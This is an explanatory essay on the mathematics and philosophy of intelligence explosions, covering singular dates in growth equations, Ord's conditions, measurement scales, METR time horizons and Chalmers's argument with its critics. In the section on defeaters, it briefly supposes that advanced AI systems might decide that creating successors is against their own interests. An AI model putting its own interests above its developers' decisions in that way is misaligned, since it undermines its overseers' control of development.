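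In the worked example, f(A) = 0.1A². A takes 9 years to climb from 1 to 10, 0.9 years from 10 to 100, and 0.09 years from 100 to 1,000. Each further tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before, so the times for all the rises, though infinitely many, add up to 10 years. With f(A) = 0.1A, every tenfold rise takes about 23 years, so the total time grows without limit.

The case f(A) = A log A lies in between. Its percentage growth rate, log A, rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) diverges, so the growth is only doubly exponential and there is no singular date. For example, with f(A) = 0.1A log A, using the natural logarithm and starting at A = 10, A squares itself every 6.9 years. It reaches 100 after 6.9 years, 10,000 after 13.9 and 100 million after 20.8. After a century it is still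 finite, with about 22,000 digits.

Multiplying f(A) by a further factor, log(log A), gives a triple exponential, which is also finite at every date, and one can keep adding nested logarithms forever with the same result. But if the last factor is raised to any power above 1, the integral converges, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec found this threshold. Small random changes to f(A) usually don't affect whether A reaches infinity in a finite time, as long as f(A) stays positive.

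Ord gives an example of how growth in this gap could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then f(A) is proportional to A log A. But he concedes that the gap is narrow in smooth models, and that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of it.

A can also be either small or very large shortly before a singular date. If f(A) = e^A and A starts at 0, the singular date is exactly one year away, but one second before it A is only about 17. In the worked example, A is more than 300 million one second before year 10.

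### Growth in steps

In smooth equations, every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, a person or machine has to design, build and test a better system before that system can contribute. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but a step in AI research can take months or years.

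Suppose that improvements in the worked example arrive once a year, so that A becomes A + 0.1A² at the end of each year. A is 1.1 after one year, 1.221 after two and 1.8 after five. In year 10, when the smooth version becomes infinite, A is only about 6.1. It then reaches 58 in year 13, about 16,000 in year 15 and about 70 trillion in year 17. But it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps come before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any super-exponential growth in steps of fixed length, even if every step multiplies A by 2^A.

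Shortening the steps gets around this. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His theorem is that growth in steps has a singular date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any finite amount. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition.

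The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed limit however many steps there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time and raise A past every finite level.

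Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the steps shrink towards zero but their total grows without limit, so there is no singular date, even if A is multiplied by 2^A at each step. If the nth step instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, the total time is about 100.6 years and A becomes infinite by then. Yet one year before the singular date, after about 10^200 steps, A has increased by only about 461.

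The slope of a growth curve is the gain in a step divided by the length of the step, and a singular date requires the slope to become infinite. Large gains alone cannot make the slope infinite in finitely many steps. In the original series of doublings, the generation time falls from 2 years to 1 year to 6 months, so the series meets Ord's conditions. According to Ord, Moravec found that the speed-up could be much weaker. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the design times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite. If it is n² times as fast, the total is finite, and it comes to about 3.3 years when the first step takes two years. The border between finite and infinite totals is again a chain of nested logarithms, n log n log(log n) and so on.

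Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time because every generation in the original series is exactly one doubling. In the yearly example, A rises about 1,600-fold between year 15 and year 16, so it doubles every 34 days on average, and the next year it doubles every 17 days. The doubling time falls towards zero, but each generation still takes a year, and there is no singular date.

Ord's argument does not require AI progress to come in distinct generations. This matters because developers improve chips, training methods and software at the same time and on different schedules. He also considers a smooth equation in which today's speed of progress depends on the level of A some time ago. With a fixed delay, that equation can produce super-exponential growth, but A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

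Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they fall for a while and then reach a floor, and each step raises A by a constant percentage, A starts by growing exponentially at the pace of human research. The curve steepens as machines take over, settles into a much faster exponential at the pace of machines, and flattens as A approaches some ceiling. A model with a singular date might fit the steepening phase well, though the date itself would have no significance.

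According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, Ord thinks self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion. But the theorem does not rule out rapid growth. A process that reaches 70 trillion in year 17 instead of infinity in year 10 is still fast, and Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Two types of growth explosion

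Aghion, Jones and Jones had already distinguished two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Type I therefore matches Ord's super-exponential growth without a singular date. The power-law equation cannot produce a Type I explosion, because growth rates are constant at r = 1 and become infinite at a finite date for any larger r.

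Type I arises in their model when machines can do every task in the production of goods. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings. The supply of workers no longer limits production, so better technology makes capital accumulate faster. If technology improves by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate of output rises exponentially, and output follows a double exponential, as it does with A log A.

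If machines can also do all the work of research, the result is Type II. New ideas then appear at the rate K × A^φ, where K is capital, A is the stock of ideas, and φ describes how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Since capital grows along with ideas, the equation behaves much like dA/dt = A^(1+φ). This is the power law with r = 1 + φ, so A reaches infinity in a finite time if φ is positive.

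Growth can also reach infinity in a version of the model where people still do some tasks, but abundant machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is also ½. The model then has a singular date if doubling ideas raises output by more than about 41 percent, with capital and labour held fixed. In a note on the online copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step of the published proof as wrong. The result still stands because he credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. If machine work is a poorer substitute for human work than this version assumes, the remaining human tasks limit growth, and it does not explode unless machines can do all of them.

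The fourth example is a machine that improves its own intelligence according to the power law with r above 1. In the model, its intelligence becomes infinite, but output does too only if the machine can also make physical work more productive without limit. Aghion and colleagues doubt that it can. They point out that computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War while economic growth has not accelerated, because output depends on the essential things that are hardest to improve. Ideas may also become harder for machines to find, as they do for people, and if φ is zero or negative, the growth rate stops rising. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, also argues that automating intelligence may well speed up growth across the economy, but that such "weak links" are likely to slow the acceleration.

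All the Type II results come from smooth equations. Ord argues that adding a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research would remove the infinity, although growth could still be super-exponential. Growth can also accelerate without being either type. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, includes the case of a permanent rise to a higher but constant growth rate, as happened in the Industrial Revolution.

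Aghion and colleagues suggest that Vinge predicted a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. Their reading of Vinge is doubtful because his account contains no infinities. Kurzweil fits Type I only if the growth rate of the technologies he describes keeps rising, because a plain exponential belongs to neither type. Kendiukhov credits Kurzweil with data that support double-exponential growth, which would be Type I.

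### Why a finite record cannot settle the question

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level from the start upwards, but measurements cover only the levels that A has already reached. Suppose a second process follows the worked example exactly until A reaches 100, in year 9.9, and then grows at a speed of 10A instead of 0.1A². The two speeds are equal at A = 100, so nobody could tell the processes apart up to that moment. In year 10, the worked example becomes infinite, while the second process is at about 272 and continues to grow exponentially.

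A quantity can also grow exponentially for decades and then reach infinity soon afterward, with nothing in the earlier data to predict the change. Suppose A grows from 1 at 10 percent a year, continuously compounded, until it reaches 1,000, which takes 69 years. If its speed is A²/10,000 per year after that, the speed doesn't jump at the changeover, but A becomes infinite ten years later.

For the same reason, accelerating growth is weak evidence of a singular date. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continues, growth is super-exponential, but A is finite at every date. Growth at the rate A log A bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, and Kendiukhov shows that it has no singular date. The upward bend that he suggests can be a sign of an approaching singularity can therefore also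 occur without one.

Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) are more optimistic about measurement in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They use the same integral as Ord and propose to estimate the exponent from records of computing power, energy use and test scores, by checking how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises. An exponent above 1 would point to a runaway, and an exponent of 1 or less would count against it. This works if the exponent stays the same at levels nobody has reached yet, which the records cannot show. Ord accepts a measured exponent above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari also propose deriving ceilings on improvement from limits on power and bandwidth. This method is better suited to ruling out a singular date, because a physical limit can apply at every level of capability.

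Even if the power law held forever, measurement noise could hide whether r is above 1. With k = 0.1 and a starting level of 1, A reaches 2.705 after ten years if r = 0.99 and 2.732 if r = 1.01. Only the process with r = 1.01 has a singular date, a thousand years away. To tell the two apart, we would have to measure A to within about one percent for a decade, and measurements of AI capability are far rougher than that.

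Von Foerster's population forecast shows that a curve can fit past data and predict well for decades without continuing to its singular date. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), he and his colleagues fitted their curve to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years. In the 1970s and 1980s, the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections. Around 1993, after three decades of successful prediction, population growth began to fall behind the curve, partly because birth rates had dropped.

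A model with a singular date can still be useful while it fits. In the worked example, A starts the final year before that date at 10 and passes every higher level by the end. If the equation held for only the first half of that year, it would still describe a doubling, and if it held until a day before the end, it would describe a rise of several hundredfold. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects the quantity in such a model to become infinite in reality. He would like frontier AI developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A long run of shrinking generation times could not prove that their total is finite, but if they stopped shrinking, that would be a reason to doubt that a singular date lies ahead, however large the gains from each step.

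## Which quantity would become infinite

The A in the power-law equation can stand for anything that grows, so a singularity date means little unless we know which quantity becomes infinite then. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. It distinguishes a speed singularity, in which computing resources become infinite, from an intelligence singularity, in which intelligence does.

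### Speed, efficiency, workers and output

Computing speed is the easiest candidate to interpret because it has a unit, operations per second. At infinite speed, a machine would finish each operation in no time, but it need not have done an infinite amount of computing before reaching that speed. In the worked example of the power law with r = 2, the machine has carried out infinitely many operations by the singular date in year 10. With r = 3, the singular date is year 5, and by then the machine has done only as much computing as it would in ten years at its original speed. With stronger feedback, most of the rise in speed comes so close to the singular date that the machine has almost no time to compute at the higher speeds.

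Efficiency is the amount of useful work an AI system does per unit of computing. Infinite efficiency would mean doing useful work without any computing. For a fixed task, that is impossible even with unlimited energy, because a program needs at least one operation to produce an answer. If today's system needs a trillion operations for a task, its successors can become at most a trillion times as efficient at that task.

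The number of AI workers depends on both the stock of computers and efficiency, so if the stock is fixed, the workforce becomes infinite only if efficiency does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this a labour explosion, since the workers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the same workers could also research how to raise their intelligence. Hutter was unsure how much would be gained from greater numbers alone. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he saw no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality.

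The long record of economic output looks hyperbolic. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years population had grown at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size, which is the case r = 2. Kremer's equations make both population and productivity infinite at a finite date. An infinite population is easy to picture, though it could not fit on the Earth. Infinite output is harder to picture because output is a sum of different goods and services, weighted by their prices. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output than a slower one, so in an index that kept today's prices forever, infinitely fast computers could make output infinite while harvests and housing stayed the same. In practice, statisticians update the prices, which keeps cheap computing from dominating the total.

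### Why faster is not the same as more intelligent

Hutter separated speed from intelligence by imagining a mind that interacts with its surroundings. If both run twice as fast, the mind makes the same decisions in the same order. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but it receives less information per thought. If only the surroundings speed up, it gets more information for each decision but has less time to consider it. Either change might improve its decisions up to a point. Hutter also asked whether, of two programs that always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence.

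The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues more bluntly, as summarized in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Unlike a dog, a chess program that searches through possible moves plays better when it has more time. As Hutter put it, more computing helps only if the decision procedure uses it well. Some procedures become perfect with unlimited computing on well-defined search problems, but many level off below the best possible result on more realistic problems, which usually involve learning. Ord suspects the same of current AI. Much of its recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may plateau where no such check exists. Machines could then have infinite computing and still be worse than people at some kinds of work.

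Speed can become infinite while intelligence stays finite, as an example from Chalmers shows. He starts with the series of speed doublings at shrinking intervals and adds a 10 percent gain in intelligence to each generation, so that both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. If the gains in intelligence instead shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, speed still becomes infinite after four years, but intelligence ends up only about 21 percent above where it started.

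### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, describes Hutter as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to thinking faster. His doubts come partly from games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, intelligence would mean winning or at least not losing. Programs easily learn a perfect strategy by playing against themselves, and nobody can play better than that, so a speed explosion in such a world would bring no intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes far too much calculation to do in practice. Chess players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

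For the world outside games, Hutter relied on a measure that he had developed with Shane Legg. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out a formal version of the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is

Υ = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that simpler environments count more. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score is between 0 and 1.

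The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation would take infinitely many steps. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike shows that the lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that minimizes reward, and that under a suitable convention an agent that acts at random scores ½.

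Hutter wrote that, at face value, such a maximum makes an intelligence explosion impossible. But he added that if people are near the bottom of the scale, machines could still rise far above them before reaching the limit. He doubted that people were already close to the top, though he could not rule it out. He also suggested that near the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which agent prevails, much as split seconds decide a race.

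The measure is a weighted average of scores that cannot exceed 1, so it cannot exceed 1 either, whatever minds are like. This ceiling comes from the design of the measure, so it is poor evidence that intelligence itself has one. The measure also depends on the complexity of each environment, which varies with the computer for which one writes the program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that this choice of computer makes the score "entirely subjective". Changing the computer can change any given agent's score, but cannot raise it above 1.

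*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the others. A machine that outperformed people only in the more complex environments would therefore score barely higher than they do. The top score also doesn't guarantee the best results on Earth. Bill Hibbard writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start out knowing about our world do better in it. He still considers AIXI Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does better in one environment without doing worse in another. A year later, Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments.

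### How a choice of scale can create an infinity

Hutter used chess to show how easily a change of scale can make a bounded quantity infinite. Suppose a program's chess intelligence, I, rises steadily as I = t until it reaches perfect play at I = 1. Scoring programs by 1/(1 − I) instead ranks them in the same order, but the score becomes infinite at t = 1. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because perfect play seems only slightly better than nearly perfect play.

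The worked example from the power law fits the same pattern. Here it is on three scales.

| Year | A | log₁₀ A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

On the last scale, hyperbolic growth is a straight line that reaches 1 in year 10. As a practical example, Ord notes that engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures (the average time it runs before making a mistake), but can also rate it by its reliability (the percentage of tasks it gets right). If each task takes an hour, a reliability of 90 percent means one failure every 10 hours, 99 percent means one every 100 hours, and 100 percent means an infinite time between failures. This is Hutter's formula with reliability in place of I.

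Ord compares such cases to a distinction in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole that contained an infinity at the event horizon as well as one at the centre. Physicists needed decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came only from the coordinates. It is a coordinate singularity, which disappears when one measures the same thing differently, as longitude has no value at the North Pole although the ice there is ordinary. The singularity at the centre is essential, because it remains whatever coordinates one uses. (Ulam's "essential singularity" was a different term, from the theory of complex functions.)

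Applying this distinction to AI takes more than mathematics, because 1 − 1/A turns any quantity A that grows towards infinity into one that never exceeds 1. If that were enough, every singular date would be a matter of coordinates. We also have to ask what the finite value on the new scale would describe. Ord sees nothing paradoxical in perfect reliability, even if many systems never achieve it. For computing speed, the natural alternative is the time per operation, which falls to zero at the singular date. Zero is finite, but an operation that takes no time is no more plausible than infinite speed.

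Taking the logarithm of a quantity changes the shape of its growth curve but not its singular date. In the table, log₁₀ A rises by only 1 for each tenfold increase in A, but it still passes every finite level by year 10. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. For example, Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, are logarithms of the odds of winning, so a chess program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. Similar measures always have the same singular dates, but one can grow exponentially while the other does not.

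### An infinite time horizon

The 50 percent time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, could become infinite without any such paradox. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often a model succeeds at each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50 percent. The model usually works much faster than the people did.

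A horizon is infinite if the success rate never falls to 50 percent, however long the task. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, its horizon is about 69 hours. At 0.1 percent it is about 693 hours, and at zero it is infinite. In this simple case, the horizon is about 0.69 times the mean time between failures.

A LessWrong post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, argues that no real system could have an infinite time horizon. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task people can. According to the post, no method reduces an error rate to exactly zero, so the chance of success approaches zero as a task gets longer. That holds if the error rate is constant, but a good worker checks a long project more carefully than a short one, so the rate can fall. If the chance of a fatal mistake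 is zero in the first hour, 1/4 in the second, 1/9 in the third, 1/16 in the fourth and so on, the chance of getting through stays above one half forever. The 50 percent horizon is then infinite, even though the system sometimes fails.

In a January note, one of the method's main authors saw "a good argument" that AGI would have an infinite time horizon (METR, 2026). If so, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project includes this assumption by making each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. If each doubling took 92 percent as long as the one before, starting at six months, the horizon would be infinite after 75 months. According to the LessWrong post, changing the model's difficulty factor from 0.92 to 1, which removes the infinity, moves its date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR found that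 an exponential fitted the record up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, which does not support the assumption.

An infinite horizon, though remarkable, would not mean infinite intelligence. According to an appendix quoted in a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, such a horizon "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI". Ord adds that the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work, Ord doubts that its growth would shorten generation times much.

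A model whose time horizon was growing toward infinity would first run out of test tasks hard enough to measure it. In April 2026, Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon. In May, METR began marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

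### Doing without a scale of intelligence

The choice of scale affects how fast progress appears to be. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

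For intelligence as a whole, people do not even agree on what to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system with many skills might still rate poorly if it needed enormous amounts of data to acquire them. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds from least to most intelligent, we could not determine from the ranking alone whether intelligence would become infinite. The three scales in the table give identical rankings, yet one of them never exceeds 1.

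Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion so that it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity, an idea some people reject. His version requires two capacities. The first, G, amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have. The second, H, is a capacity people care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. If these conditions hold and nothing interferes, both G and H explode. Whether a given H is linked to G in this way is a substantial question, and Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. But H could also rise indirectly, if better designers chose to build systems with more of it.

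This answers the complaint that nobody agrees on what intelligence is. The argument still needs numbers, because "proportionately better" means nothing until someone defines what makes one programmer 10 percent better than another. Chalmers notes that for any measure on which the original argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. If a score rises by 10 percent each generation, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage. The logarithm still grows without limit, but it may take vastly longer to reach a hundred times the human level. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that match people's intuitions about intelligence.

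One could instead choose a capacity with a natural unit, such as the time a system needs to finish a fixed programming job. That gives "twice as good" a clear meaning, but it measures speed, and infinite speed would mean finishing the job in no time. Chalmers does not need an infinite value for his conclusion. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in G, gains of 10 percent per generation reach it in 49 generations, and G could then stop growing.

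## The argument that self-improving machines would bring it about

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences of his 1966 paper. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than they can. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

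Chalmers filled in a missing step by arguing that people can design whatever they have built, so a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. This shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. The improvements might shrink so fast that the series never gets far above the human level, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

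Chalmers's own version uses three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after (within decades), and that AI++ will follow soon after that. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to.

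David Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This lets him set aside the argument by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a machine could behave just like a person and still have no mind, since a mindless machine with superintelligent output would still change the world.

### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments that people will build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so much faster.

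The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that a computer could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers replied that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some unusual physical process, as Penrose believed, engineers could build machines that use it too. Chalmers was more troubled by the possibility that something non-physical helps to drive behaviour and that no machine could reproduce it. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter settled.

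In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. One, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, weakened the argument from evolution. Intelligence may evolve on only a handful of planets in the universe, but anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so its evolution on Earth tells us little about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Chalmers accepted much of this and now used the evolutionary argument only as supporting evidence.

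Machine learning has since made the premise easier to defend. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By 2026 an OpenAI system had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The futurist Ramez Naam calls this narrow superintelligence, but adds that the models need far more training data than people do and fail at some tasks people find easy. Whether AI in Chalmers's sense already exists therefore depends on how much weight one gives to these failures. Chalmers also noted that a system well below the human level overall could start the loop of self-improvement if it were good enough at designing better systems.

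Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+ relies on extendible methods, his term for methods that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

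An opponent could reply that human intelligence is already at or near the maximum. Chalmers thought it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only just reached the ceiling. The logician Selmer Bringsjord instead used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers can only create other ordinary computers, and that superintelligence would require something more powerful. But mice, apes and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that even Einstein came near the limit of what an ordinary computer could do, so his theorem has no bearing on the premise.

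### The proportionality assumption

The step from AI+ to superintelligence rests on an induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than the people who made it. Chalmers claims that this machine can make another at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and that each later machine can do the same. After enough repetitions, the machines would exceed any fixed multiple of human intelligence.

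The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer's ability to create intelligent systems rises at least in proportion to its own intelligence. Under this thesis, if one designer is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink exponentially, in which case their total would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it improves on its maker by at least the original margin. This keeps the argument valid, but McDermott's doubt then applies to whether the next machine in the series will ever exist. Chalmers agreed that the argument may largely depend on this, and was mildly disappointed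 that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

The thesis doesn't have to be exactly true for machines to become a hundred times as intelligent as people. With constant gains of 10 percent per generation, they reach that level after 49 generations. If each gain is 98 percent of the one before (10 percent, then 9.8, then 9.6), they reach it in generation 144 and level off at about 130 times the human level. If each gain is 97 percent of the one before, they level off at about 26 times. A few generations wouldn't be enough to tell the last two cases apart, so early success would be poor evidence for the later steps.

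Chalmers offered one historical example in support. Alan Turing was not vastly more capable than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this example weak. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and nobody denies that returns can be high at the start. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. If the example concerns design ability alone, it is not obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything.

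Those criticisms seem right to the extent that one example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations, but they do not refute the thesis. Chalmers also argued that designers can sometimes see a promising approach that is very different from their current one and switch to it directly, without improving designs step by step. This makes dead ends less likely, but it does not show that later improvements would be as large as earlier ones.

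A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers thought the superteacher argument probably fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because the human brain's capacity limits what any teacher can achieve. The comparison is not exact, since AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the hardware and the learning algorithm. But it does show that Good's argument doesn't prove anything without an assumption about returns.

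Chalmers had a second argument in case intelligence did level off early. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us, he argued, even if it never had a thought that a person couldn't have. That may be true, but Chalmers had himself stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so the argument supports only a speed explosion, not an intelligence explosion.

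### Defeaters

Chalmers distinguishes between defeaters that come from circumstances, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and those that come from motives. People might not want to build AI+, or might forbid it, and AI+ systems might decide that creating successors is against their own interests. He considers motives the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz used the idea of defeaters against the argument. According to Chalmers, Prinz reasoned that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably arisen already and created many simulated worlds, and we probably live in one. He thought our creators would then destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that scientists mostly run simulations in bulk and look only at the statistics, so our creators may not be watching and may have little to fear. Prinz also suggested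 that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy us first. Chalmers accepted this, since his conclusion holds only if no such disaster happens.

That concession could make the conclusion empty if it allowed enough exceptions. Chalmers limits this risk by counting only some of the possible obstacles to superintelligence as defeaters. If returns diminish so fast that machines cannot design better machines, a premise of the argument is false regardless of any proviso.

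The motives for slowing or continuing AI development are no longer hypothetical. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down the improvement of their models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Chalmers had heard the usual objection years earlier from cadets and staff at West Point, who thought the United States would not block such research because a foreign power would then get there first.

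### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence. He denies that their intelligence would then grow rapidly for long enough to exceed human intelligence by as much as human intelligence exceeds that of mice. He argues that such a claim starts with a low probability, so its defenders need strong evidence.

His most important reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chipmakers kept up Moore's law only by putting more people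 and money into research. Machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

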